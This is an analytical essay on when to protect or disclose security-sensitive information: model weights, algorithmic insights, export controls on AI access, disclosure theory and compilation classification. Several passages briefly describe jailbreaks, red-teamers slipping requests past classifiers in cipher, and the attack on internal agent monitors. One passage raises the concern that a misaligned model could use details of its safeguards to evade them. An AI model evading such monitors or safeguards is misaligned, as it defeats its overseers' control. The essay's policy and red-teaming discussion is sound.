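Weights are also unusually easy to control as a category, partly because the file is so large. An employee could memorise a model's architecture but not its weights. If a developer limited outgoing traffic from the relevant servers to 10 megabits per second, a two-terabyte file would take more than 18 days to leave, and somebody might notice the transfer in that time. RAND adds that although people use the weights constantly, most uses don't require permission to read the whole file. Staff can work through an interface that runs the model without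 letting anybody copy the weights.

The approaches differ on less obvious files, such as the weights of a model that a developer retired two years ago. A rule covering all unpublished weights protects them. Under an attack-based test, the answer depends on what a thief could download for free. If an open model is just as capable, the stolen one gives him little uplift. It may still give him some, because weights can reveal techniques that the developer still uses, and he might practise on the old model to get past safeguards that its successor shares. An analyst could easily spend a week on this question and still conclude that the weights need protection.

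Category control can leave dangerous small models unprotected. Suppose a developer trains a small model on data about pathogens to find out how much harm someone could do with it. If the category covers only weights above some amount of training computation, it excludes this model's weights. An attack-based test would protect them immediately.

A rule covering "all model weights" without an exception for openly released models would require a company to secure its own copy of a file that anyone can download. NERC avoided this mistake by excluding public vendor manuals.

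RAND mentions a compromise that seems better than either approach alone. A developer could match its security to a model's assessed risk, but apply strict measures by default to any potentially risky model that nobody has assessed yet. Category control would then cover the dangerous early period, and an attack-based test would decide what happens afterwards. Without a deadline, though, the assessment may never happen, as with companies' claims at FERC.

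### RAND's security levels, and the know-how they were not built for

A developer that decides to protect its weights must still decide how strongly to protect them. RAND's 2024 report sorted attackers by resources and skill into five *operational capacities*, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Each capacity has a matching security level. A developer at level 3 should be able to stop most attackers of capacity 3, such as organised criminals, but shouldn't expect to stop those of capacity 4.

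The levels are based on expert opinion rather than trial attacks. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six national security officials, and asked them how feasible each type of attack was for each kind of attacker. Most commented on fewer than half of the attack types, and the published scores are rough averages. A developer can reasonably use the scale to find its weakest defences, but reaching level 4 does not guarantee security.

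*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), by another RAND team, extends the scheme from weights to know-how. It defines *algorithmic insights* as new techniques, methods or design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Others concern what developers do after the main training run, such as teaching a model from human ratings of its answers or running a finished model cheaply.

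A thief who steals a model's weights gets one working model, while a thief who steals an insight can build every later model better, but only if he has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use training from human ratings as an example. Someone who had stolen the method before its publication would have had no model to run, but he could have made each model he trained afterwards much more useful. A thief without a data centre would gain far less, though he could sell the method to someone who had one.

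Category control works badly for insights because the same insight can exist in several forms. A training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it. Even if a company secured every listed file, a thief could still get the recipe by talking to an engineer. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to match specific protections to types of insight, saying that such a mapping would be incomplete and potentially misleading.

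The definition also requires judgement, because a clerk can recognise a weights file but would have to understand the research to know whether a technique "materially" improves a model. An insight's value also has little to do with its size. Participants in the RAND study thought an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. Listing "algorithmic insights" as a protected category would therefore bring back the item-by-item judgement that category control was supposed to avoid.

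RAND proposes *compartmentalisation*, which limits how many people know any one insight and how many know the whole. The extended scheme again has five levels. Level 3 includes formal data classification, divided networks and a programme for detecting disloyal or careless staff. Levels 4 and 5 can involve isolated facilities with shielding against stray electromagnetic signals, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. RAND warns that these measures would probably change how the organisation works, and that some may need government help.

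The evidence on insights is thinner than the evidence on weights. Twenty experts took part, half of them without attending the workshop in person. They agreed in rating human informants and failures by the developer's own staff as highly feasible routes for attackers at all five capacities. If they are right, technical controls that work well for weights will be much less effective for insights. A company might sensibly keep its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, which the scheme allows. The paper explicitly takes no position on which insights a company should protect.

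### Why outputs raise a different question

An adversary doesn't always need the weights or the insights, because he can ask a commercially available model for what he wants. American export law already controls some of the answers, because it covers technical information according to its purpose. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that instructions for building a missile guidance system are controlled whether an engineer or a model wrote them.

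The Law Reform Institute, working with an expert who had classified defence items for the State Department, asked models from four leading American developers plain questions. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled defence data in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right, so the test shows that models can produce controlled information but not how much it would help a weapons programme. Like GAO, the institute published its finding but held back the details, withholding the categories it had tested to avoid giving others a roadmap.

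A developer can lock up weights because they are one file that exists before anyone asks for it. Outputs don't exist until a user types a request, and their number is unlimited. An expert may need hours to decide whether an output is controlled, and also has to know the user's nationality and location, which the user can lie about. Public information is exempt, but a model may combine public facts into something that nobody has published, as Morland did. Blocking every answer that touches on aerospace, advanced manufacturing or another controlled field would be a true category control, but it would make the model useless to many engineers. So for outputs, category control loses its main practical advantage, that a clerk or a simple filter can apply it.

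### From exporting weights to exporting access

Export law is the most developed category control that applies to AI. The Commerce Department identifies the goods, software and technology under its authority, and companies may need a licence to send them abroad. They may also need one to release controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which is called a *deemed export*. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed extending these controls to model weights through its Diffusion Rule, according to Just Security.

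The first known use against a particular frontier model came in June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, and it covered more than weights. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards for public use. An Amazon researcher then found an apparent *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards that might let users carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive told officials about it, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

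On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company said it couldn't shut out only foreigners at such short notice, and it disabled both models for everyone.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a controlled item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being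 diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that one export control expert believed the department had never used the interim control power before.

Accounts of the letter differ on how much Lutnick explained. The same article reports that he named the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if he named the risk that the regulation requires but offered no evidence for it.

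Lawyers doubted that the order was valid. Anthropic's weights stayed on its servers, and customers used the models remotely. Export control experts told reporters that the regulations don't cover remote access. Mondaq calls two of the government's claims novel: that an AI model is an item under export law, and that giving someone access to it is an export. The dispute ended before a court had to decide. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. In return, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

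We can learn little from the episode about controls on weights, since nobody claimed that the weights had leaked. But it does show that officials with a specific worry can issue a much broader order. The worry was attack-based, about a particular bypass and particular foreign agencies. The order covered all foreign persons and every use of the models, and in practice it cut off American customers too. Anthropic also said that the bypass had found only minor flaws, which other public models could find too. The company had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, the shutdown hurt defenders more than attackers, who could switch to another model.

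The order also lacked the predictability that people usually expect from a category control. A company can plan around a published list, but Anthropic learned of its obligation by letter, three days after releasing a product that the government had reportedly tested and approved. That same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of partners. The government approved access "customer by customer", according to a company memo cited in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. A voluntary framework for reviewing models has followed, though most of it is still confidential.

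### How a category goes stale

Anyone who writes a list has to guess how long it will stay accurate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite figures that can be used to estimate how quickly a list would become outdated in AI. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Meanwhile, the computation developers used for their largest models grew about fivefold a year.

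Suppose a law covers the weights of every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, and only the most capable models exceed that threshold when the law takes effect. If both trends continue, a developer will be able to match those models two years later with an eighth of the computation, and the law will not cover the resulting weights. By then the largest models will use 25 times the threshold, so the law will also cover a growing number of unremarkable models that worry nobody.

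China's DeepSeek is an example of the first half of this. Partly because of better algorithms, its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with roughly a tenth of the computation. Reports of a similar gap in cost are less reliable. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts estimate that it spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

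Regulators could revise the threshold, but not quickly. According to Mark and Scher, a significant new rule can take up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days or more of public comment, and up to another 90 days of final review. That is about eight months, not counting drafting, which is long enough for the computation needed to halve. A five-year designation like FERC's would be much too long, since at that rate the computation needed would fall about 180-fold before the designation expired.

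How much this matters depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, an old model may become less of a threat as defenders use newer ones to find and fix the flaws it could exploit. Help with a biological weapon is different, because better models don't make a pathogen less deadly. For that risk, the release of an equally capable open model would be a reason to stop protecting the closed one, since secrecy would then keep few people from getting the same help, but it wouldn't mean that the original decision to protect the model had been too cautious.

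Export law has a partial remedy in its *foreign availability* rules, which let the Commerce Department relax a control when comparable items are available abroad. But officials apply these rules case by case, so they have to make the kind of comparison that category control was meant to avoid. They may also have little reason to hurry, because an official who releases something dangerous can expect an inquiry, while hardly anyone will notice if he keeps a harmless file secret for another year.

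Excess secrecy about weights does fairly little harm, because few outsiders need the file itself. The same rule would do far more damage if it covered everything a developer knows about a dangerous model. The results of safety tests would then be secret too, and customers, researchers and legislators would have to take the developer's word for what the tests had found.

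## The case for disclosure by default, and the evidence on whether secrecy stops attackers

Many large buildings, such as hotels and office blocks, use a master-key system, in which each ordinary key opens one door and the manager's key opens them all. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out the master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. But according to Crypto-Gram (2003), the newsletter of the security expert Bruce Schneier, the attack was a hundred years old and Blaze had only rediscovered it. Designs that resisted it existed but were uncommon, because customers didn't understand the risk and locksmiths knowingly kept selling the flawed kind.

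A dishonest locksmith could have used the attack at any time. The building's owner, who might have paid for a better lock, probably didn't know about it. Supporters of disclosure by default think this is typical, and that secrecy mainly keeps defenders ignorant, because attackers look hard for weaknesses and tell one another what they find, while most customers never look. Once the weakness is public, owners can check their locks, buyers can insist on a better product, and regulators can ask the supplier why it did nothing.

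Publication also puts pressure on suppliers. Crypto-Gram claims that software companies wouldn't spend time or money fixing flaws until people began to publish them routinely. Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, gives an economic reason to expect this in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). He argues that companies with monopoly power will tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society, and that government agencies, which face no market, have strong incentives to do the same. He therefore criticised a bill that would have exempted computer security information from freedom-of-information law, arguing that it might leave the suppliers of weak security with too little reason to improve.

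### Kerckhoffs's principle

Programmers often put the case for openness as a slogan, "there is no security through obscurity". The idea predates computers. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a good cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*, published in a French military journal. The second, which the online reference page *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives in French, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

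The principle doesn't apply to the *key*, the piece of information that sets one user's messages apart from another's. In a simple cipher, the system is to replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and the key is that number. If a prisoner reveals the number, the army can choose another that evening. If the army had relied on keeping the system secret and the enemy discovered it, the army would need a new cipher and would have to retrain everyone who used the old one.

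This cipher fails Kerckhoffs's test, because an enemy who knows the system needs to try only 25 numbers. Designers of modern ciphers aim for so many possible keys that no known computer could try them all. The method of RSA, which is widely used on the internet, is entirely public, and each user keeps one key private.

Kerckhoffs advised designers to assume that the enemy has a cipher's manual, but he didn't say that armies should publish it. Publication also doesn't repair a weak system. Suppose that a substation's remote link has no password and is safe only because few people know the number to dial. The link fails Kerckhoffs's test, but posting the number online would only attract intruders. Its owner should add a password and keep the number secret until then.

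Much sensitive information is neither a key nor a general method. For example, if a map of a company's network leaks, the company can't change the network as easily as it could change a password. Kerckhoffs's principle advises against depending on the map's secrecy, but it gives little guidance on whether to hide the map.

### When hiding works: a building and a program

Swire tried to explain why programmers distrust secrecy while soldiers rely on it. His main example is a leaf-covered pit with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The first trespasser probably falls in. If his companions see him fall, they walk around the pit, and if one of them tells the world where it is, the trap never works again.

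Secrecy therefore works worse the more often attackers can try, the more they learn from each attempt, and the more freely they share what they learn. Swire combines these factors into a single measure of how closely each attack resembles a first attack. Defenders can make later attacks more like first attacks by changing their hidden defenses between attempts. Defenders also learn from attacks, which Swire counts as a benefit of openness because a system that many people have tested tends to become stronger.

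Guards at a warehouse might hide a few alarm sensors and vary their patrol. A burglar risks arrest each time he tries to break in. If the guards catch him, he has learned where one sensor is, but he can hardly use that knowledge, and they can move the sensor the next day. Publishing the sensor plan would help the next burglar a great deal and the guards very little, since few readers would suggest improvements.

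A widely used program is different, because an attacker can practise on his own copy. Swire imagines a designer who knows of twelve ways to break into a program and sets traps on eleven of them that permanently freeze the copy. An attacker with one copy has a 1 in 12 chance of choosing the way without a trap. With twelve copies he is certain to find it, after six or seven attempts on average, and he risks only the copies that freeze. He can then post the method online, where others can use it against every other copy. The designer can fix the weakness with a *patch*, a correction to the program, but it has to reach millions of users and is unlikely to escape attackers' notice.

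*Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, argues that secrecy helps little when an attacker can easily probe a system, and more when probing is impossible, expensive or pointless. An AI model that people use over the internet falls between these cases. Users can probe it repeatedly, but they never hold a copy, and the developer can monitor them and change the model's defences quickly.

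Swire makes an exception for surveillance. A burglar who walks past a hidden camera doesn't learn that it is there, so the camera may work as well on the hundredth burglar as on the first. Hiding it can make sense even against repeated attacks, as long as nobody reveals it by publishing the pictures.

In the 2004 version of the model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, Swire sorts disclosures by how much they help each side. He names four types:

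| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The sensor plan falls in the military category, and a street map would fall in the public domain. Information sharing is the harder category. For example, a warning between banks about a fraud in progress could be just as useful to other fraudsters. The obvious response is to tell only the banks. Swire thinks wide disclosure has more to offer when defenders are numerous, cannot be reached privately, and cannot be ordered to install a fix.

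By these criteria, a grid company's network map falls in the same category as military information, because the company knows the few people who defend the network and can give them orders. A flaw in a popular brand of controller is harder to classify, because hundreds of companies may own one and some of them will be hard to reach through private channels.

Swire's model can't settle close cases. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, admired his paper but called it "semi-mathematical" because its variables take the values "high" and "low" instead of numbers. Others rejected the comparison with buildings altogether. Aitel (2004), who worked at the security company Immunity, replied to Swire on a mailing list that people know when their chair has been stolen but may not know when they have been hacked.

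Aitel's objection seems right, and it weakens the argument for secrecy more than the argument for openness. The warehouse guards know when to move the sensor because they have caught a burglar beside it. A company that can't tell whether an intruder has copied its network map may keep relying on the map's secrecy for years after the theft.

### What happens after a flaw becomes public

Publishing a flaw also informs attackers who hadn't already found it. According to Crypto-Gram (2001), the danger then rises by "orders of magnitude" once somebody writes a tool that exploits the flaw. It falls when the software company issues a patch, but never to zero, because many computers don't get the patch. Schneier suggests plotting the danger over time and minimizing the area under the curve, which he calls the *window of exposure*.

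Comparing the number of attacks before and after publication can mislead, and the window of exposure shows why. In a made-up example, a few criminals know about a flaw and use it against 2 computers a day. If nobody else learns of it for 1,000 days, they attack 2,000 computers.

Now suppose somebody publishes the flaw on the first day. Attacks jump to 50 a day for the 30 days it takes to write and distribute a patch, then fall to 1 a day against unpatched computers. The total is 2,470, so publication does harm. If the company had a patch ready and most users installed it within 10 days, the total would be 1,490, and publication would do good. A researcher who compared the days before and after publication would see the same jump in both cases, from 2 attacks a day to 50.

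Attacks are also harder to count before a flaw is published, because defenders don't yet know what to look for. A study could therefore show a steep rise after publication partly because people had started looking. To judge a disclosure policy, a researcher would need the total number of attacks over time and an estimate of how long the flaw would otherwise have stayed open.

Whether disclosure does more good than harm depends heavily on whether the flaw can be patched. Researchers who find software flaws usually warn the company first and publish later, which gives it time to prepare a patch. This compromise keeps most of the pressure that publication creates, because the company has a deadline, and it shortens the most dangerous period, when the flaw is public but unpatched. It helps less when no patch is possible.

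### AI research and harms that nobody can patch

AI researchers took up many of these arguments in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the weights of its larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

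Critics of OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 also borrowed from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that an attacker could easily rebuild it too. One of them pointed out that researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw, whereas OpenAI was waiting several months. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code so that others could study the threat.

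Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that both sides were relying on conclusions from a field where patches work unusually well. They proposed assessing the balance separately for each kind of knowledge. A publication helps an attacker only if he can use the knowledge and couldn't have got it otherwise. The most capable attackers could get it anyway and the least capable couldn't use it, so most of the benefit goes to a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers in between.

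Which attackers benefit most from a publication depends on what researchers publish. A paper with an original idea mostly helps skilled people who would not quite have thought of it themselves. Working code helps people with less skill, because skilled people could have written it from the paper. Model weights help people who can't afford to train a model. A developer can therefore choose which attackers to help least by publishing some of these and withholding others.

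Disclosure helps defenders if a remedy exists and they can distribute it easily. For software, a programmer can often write the remedy within weeks, and computers may install it automatically. At the other extreme, Shevlane and Dafoe mention research on enriching uranium. A centrifuge blueprint helps a government build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour protect itself. Blaze's master-key attack was closer to the uranium case, because the only simple and complete remedy he knew of was to replace the whole system with one that had no master key.

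Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to be hard to patch because they exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They relied on people recognising one another by voice, a useful habit that is very hard to give up. A company can tell its staff to ring back on a known number before they transfer money, but each company has to adopt this rule separately, and it slows down every genuine call.

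Software that detects AI output is a less promising remedy than it looks, because a forger with a copy of the detector can discard the fake articles it recognises and publish the rest. The Grover team filtered fake articles this way and found that the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. This is a reason to keep the detector private even if its designers publish everything else.

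Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing helps attackers more than defenders for a significant fraction of AI research, and that this happens more often than with software flaws. They offer a framework and examples but don't count attacks, so the size of that fraction remains unknown. They also leave out other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and the ability to hold laboratories to account, so a paper could help attackers more than defenders and still deserve publication.

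#### Flaws that a developer can fix

More recent evidence concerns safeguards, a part of AI that does resemble software. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which companies let outsiders examine their safeguards. A researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers access to classifiers that weren't public. The testers found universal jailbreaks and ways to slip requests past the classifiers in cipher, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards.

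These flaws had patches. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct a safeguard once for every user, which is faster than updating millions of separate computers. Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism therefore seems to apply more to what a model enables people to do than to faults in the measures around it. For a model with published weights, this distinction mostly disappears, because the developer can't correct the copies that other people hold.

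The companies chose who saw the classifiers, which in Swire's terms is information sharing, so the tests don't show that they should have told everyone. The paper recommends something similar for models that companies use internally, with high-level or redacted summaries for the public and details for regulators and trusted third parties. Part of its reason for caution is that a misaligned model could use details about its safeguards to evade them, a threat that earlier writers on disclosure didn't have to consider.

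The paper also revives the older argument that disclosure puts pressure on companies. When a company publicly describes its safeguards, outsiders can check its later conduct against that description, and the company may try harder if its rivals look more responsible. A redacted summary can create some of this pressure, but only if it is specific enough for somebody to notice when the company departs from it.

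### RAND's search through 629 public datasets

After September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists would use government maps and data to choose targets. In *Mapping the Risks*, a 2004 study, RAND tested whether such data would help them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency sponsored the study, with the US Geological Survey as a partner. Both agencies produce maps, so they may have had an interest in a finding that maps are harmless.

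RAND's researchers first imagined attacks on infrastructure, military sites and cultural landmarks, estimated the damage, and considered what information each attack required. They then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes or offices, in 30 agencies and departments, that published geospatial information (anything tied to a place, from satellite images to written descriptions). From these they picked 629 datasets that looked most likely to contain something sensitive about important sites.

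The researchers judged how useful each dataset would be to an attacker and whether he could get the same or similar information elsewhere. To find alternatives, they searched more than 2,000 non-federal websites and identified over 300 sources. The results were:

| Judgement | Share of the 629 datasets | Number this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: the attacker could not carry out the attack without it | None | 0 |
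| Potentially useful to an attacker | Fewer than 6% | At most 37 |
| Potentially useful and not available elsewhere | Fewer than 1% | At most 6 |

No government could easily have controlled some of the alternative sources. The federal Minerals Management Service published a map showing the Houchin oil platform off California, but so did Santa Barbara County, and the platform was also on a commercial nautical chart. A scuba-diving magazine described swimming conditions around offshore platforms. A cyclist had posted photographs of the inside of a major dam.

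The study found that public sources had abundant information for choosing a target but little for planning an attack on it, such as a plant's internal layout, weak points and current security routine. RAND recommended looking more closely at any dataset that contained such details. Maps also deserved more care when they might reveal a location whose importance isn't obvious to someone standing next to it, such as a choke point in a power grid.

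Attackers who lacked the plans needed to place a small bomb precisely could also adapt by using a larger one, attacking another part of the site, or choosing another site. RAND concluded that a defender would have to deny them every relevant source, because they needed only one that was good enough. This makes it harder for secrecy to prevent attacks in general, though secrecy might still protect a particular building by sending the attackers somewhere else.

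Because RAND deliberately picked suspicious-looking datasets, the share of useful ones among all federal data was probably even lower than 6 per cent. But it did its research in 2002, after FERC and other agencies had removed documents from public view, so the most dangerous material may have been gone before RAND could sample it. Agencies had also withdrawn or restricted the few datasets that RAND judged both useful and unique.

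Analysts made these judgements without having a team of mock attackers try to use the data. RAND said it could conclude neither that federal data gave attackers a special benefit nor that it gave them none. The title of its press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), sounds more certain. Still, even if half of RAND's judgements that datasets weren't useful to attackers were wrong, an agency that withdrew all 629 datasets would have withdrawn hundreds with no security benefit.

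### Usefulness without a substitute

RAND turned the two judgements into a procedure for officials. They first consider whether a dataset would help someone choose a target or plan an attack. If it would, they consider whether an attacker could readily get the information elsewhere, including by visiting the site without much risk of being caught. They weigh the benefit of restricting the dataset against the harm to everyone else who uses it only if the dataset would help an attacker and the information is not readily available elsewhere.

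An attack-based test needs both of the first two conditions, because the uplift from a document depends on what the attacker would do without it. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of success with no map, 15 per cent with the government's map, and 14 per cent with a chart from a shop. The government's map is useful, since it raises his chance by 5 percentage points compared with having no map. But withholding it lowers his chance by only 1 point, because he will buy the chart instead.

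FERC's "could be useful" condition covers only the first comparison. FERC and NERC made the second separately, when they excluded some information that was already public.

A substitute counts only if the attacker can use it. If he must climb a fence to draw his own map, he risks arrest, so the substitute is worse than the chart. A foreign intelligence service may have substitutes that a lone attacker lacks, so an official who considers only the most capable adversary will conclude that almost nothing is worth hiding. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against focusing on a single adversary in this way for AI research, and recommend considering all potential wrongdoers together.

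Shevlane and Dafoe also disagree with part of the reasoning behind RAND's second filter. Researchers sometimes defend a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this argument aside and choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. Otherwise each group could publish because the others will, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

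The two positions fit different situations. An agency official in 2002 couldn't recall nautical charts that were already on sale, so it was reasonable to treat their availability as fixed. If only three or four AI developers know a technique, they might agree to keep it to themselves, and none of them should treat publication by the others as inevitable. RAND's evidence includes both situations. Some of the non-federal sources had got their data from federal agencies, so their copies might eventually have gone out of date if the agencies had withdrawn the originals.

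The third filter is the hardest to apply, because RAND found no comprehensive study of the value of public access to such data. Officials are more likely to think of the attack that a map might enable than of the local fire service that uses it, so they will probably restrict too much if they have to guess at both the risk and the benefit.

Adding the first two conditions brings an attack-based test much closer to disclosure by default, which requires a specific reason for withholding a document. A holder who shows that the document is useful to attackers and has no substitute has given such a reason. The two approaches still differ when the holder can't show either, as RAND often couldn't.

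### Attackers who search with AI

RAND's researchers needed several months just to search the federal websites and assess what they found. An attacker in 2002 would have needed similar patience to find the dam photographs on a cyclist's page. AI models can now search and read public sources for an attacker, which affects the two conditions in opposite ways.

Substitutes for withheld information are now easier to find. If an attacker can use a model to locate the nautical chart, the county map and the diving article in a few minutes, withholding the federal map hinders them even less than it did in 2004. This strengthens the case for releasing any item that has a public equivalent. It also makes partial restrictions less useful, such as FERC's practice of keeping some maps off the internet but available in a reading room, unless the reading room has the only copy.

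But AI models may make more of what an attacker finds useful to him. RAND noted that planning an attack often depends on knowledge from engineering textbooks or from people who have run a similar plant. An attacker without that knowledge could do little with a technical drawing. A model that explains the drawing supplies some of that knowledge, and so extends the Goldilocks zone to less capable people. GAO's test of four commercial models doesn't show how much this help adds to what an ordinary search provides.

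An attacker with a good model would therefore probably find more than RAND's 6 per cent of datasets useful, but a smaller share of those useful datasets would probably lack a substitute. These changes have opposite effects on the share of all datasets that are both useful and without a substitute, which RAND put at under 1 per cent, so that figure can't be updated without knowing which change is larger. It is best read as a finding about human searchers in 2002.

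The difference between choosing a target and planning an attack should hold up better. A model can't retrieve a guard rota that nobody has published. But it may be able to guess a plant's layout from satellite images, equipment catalogues and drawings of similar plants, and RAND's study excluded information created by combining sources.

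## Whether harmless items stay harmless in combination

RAND's researchers judged public datasets largely one at a time. The grid similarly exempts pieces of information that pose no threat "by themselves". But an intruder can combine them. He might find a device's name in a job advertisement, its address in a contractor's email and its software version in a supplier's press release. Together, these details make up much of one row of the audit table, which the company would never publish.

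Supporters of the exemption point out that almost any fact could be the last one an attacker needs, so a company that protected every such fact would protect almost everything it knows. Critics worry that if officials clear each item separately, all the items needed for an attack will eventually become public.

### The uplift from one more item

How much an item helps an attacker depends on what he already has. If K stands for everything the adversary already knows, and P for a probability, then:

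uplift of an item = P(success given K and the item) − P(success given K)

Suppose an electricity company holds two minor documents. A brochure names the model of gateway at a particular substation. A training slide explains how engineers log in to that model remotely, without naming any site. To use invented numbers, an attacker with neither document has a 1 per cent chance of breaking in. With either one alone the chance is 2 per cent, and with both it is 20 per cent, because the attacker then knows where to go and what to do there. The company exempts any item that raises the chance of a break-in by less than 5 percentage points.

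Judged alone, each document adds 1 point and is exempt. Once the company has published the brochure, K includes it, and the slide adds 18 points. If the company had published the slide first, the brochure would have added the 18 points instead. Which document is exempt therefore depends on the order of release, which may be accidental.

A designation therefore can't be final. The company has to reconsider the slide whenever related information becomes public, including through a leak or on someone else's website. Even this process fails if two departments check one document each and publish on the same morning, because each correctly finds an uplift of 1 point for its own document, while the two documents together give the attacker 19.

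An official could average over the two possible orders, which gives each document an uplift of 9.5 points. Both would then fail the test, although withholding either one would be enough. It seems better to judge the pair together and publish whichever document people need more.

Reconsidering each item also fails when the danger builds up slowly. If ten items each add 4 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, that chance rises from 1 per cent to 41, yet every item passes, even if the company updates K each time. To catch this, the company would have to limit the total uplift since some fixed date. The item that exceeded the limit would be no more dangerous than the ones before it, so whoever asked for it might reasonably complain.

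Combination can also make an item less sensitive, because it adds little for an attacker who already has a substitute.

Nobody can measure these probabilities to within a percentage point, but anyone who claims that an item is dangerous in combination should at least be able to describe what is in K and why the item changes the attacker's chances.

### Protecting the list or protecting a piece

NERC's definition exempts a single network address only if it is "without context", but doesn't specify what counts as context. If context means the rest of the page, a clerk can check for it by reading the page. If it means anything an attacker might know, the exemption depends on K, and nobody can apply it without first finding out what is already public. The definition also doesn't specify how many addresses make a protected "collection".

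American classification law is more explicit. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship". That relationship must itself meet the standards for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it. For the brochure and the slide, the relationship would be that a particular login method works at a particular substation. As for any classification, the official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. A large collection of unclassified papers therefore stays unclassified unless someone can explain what they reveal together.

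The clause has an obvious weakness because an adversary who gets the unclassified pieces can compile them himself. Arvin Quist, the historian of classification, made this objection in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter that closely follows his 1992 article. He relied on a principle from the Department of Energy's guides that officials must not divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified. If somebody cuts a secret picture into a jigsaw puzzle, at least one key piece has to stay secret, or anyone could put the picture back together. Quist thought that when harmless pieces seem to reveal a secret, an official has probably misjudged one of them and should classify it. He treated a compilation differently if an expert had added something to it, such as a judgement about which figures were reliable.

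Quist also argued that an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so any number of them add up to zero damage. This assumes that damage is additive, but in the example two documents that add 1 point each on their own add 19 together. His principle about the key piece still holds, because withholding either document keeps the attacker at 2 per cent.

The objection also assumes that an adversary can get any unclassified information, but much of it isn't public. A company's device addresses may be spread over hundreds of emails and work orders, and an intruder would have to break into many accounts to collect them unless he found a single table that listed them all. Protecting the table while exempting the individual addresses makes sense as long as the addresses stay scattered.

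For large sets, officials must decide how many pieces are too many to release. Quist cites a hypothetical rule under which the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified. The rule does not cover 23 silos, or 499. Some real guides on communications equipment protected any "substantially complete" inventory, which left each reader to decide whether that meant 75 per cent or 99. In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission gave more workable guidance for production and shipping records that would reveal a significant total if added up. It told officials to classify enough of the records that nobody could assemble a revealing number of the others.

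An agency that answers requests individually can keep track of what it has given out. In a case that ended in 1982, a newspaper reporter asked for the US Army's ratings of all 168 major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings of a single unit were unclassified. The trial court ordered the Army to release them all, remarking that different people could have asked for one unit each. The Army answered that it would have noticed such an attempt early and refused further requests. The appeal court sided with the Army, mostly because it deferred to the Army's reading of its own regulation. If the Army had put the first hundred ratings on a website, it could not have known who was collecting them.

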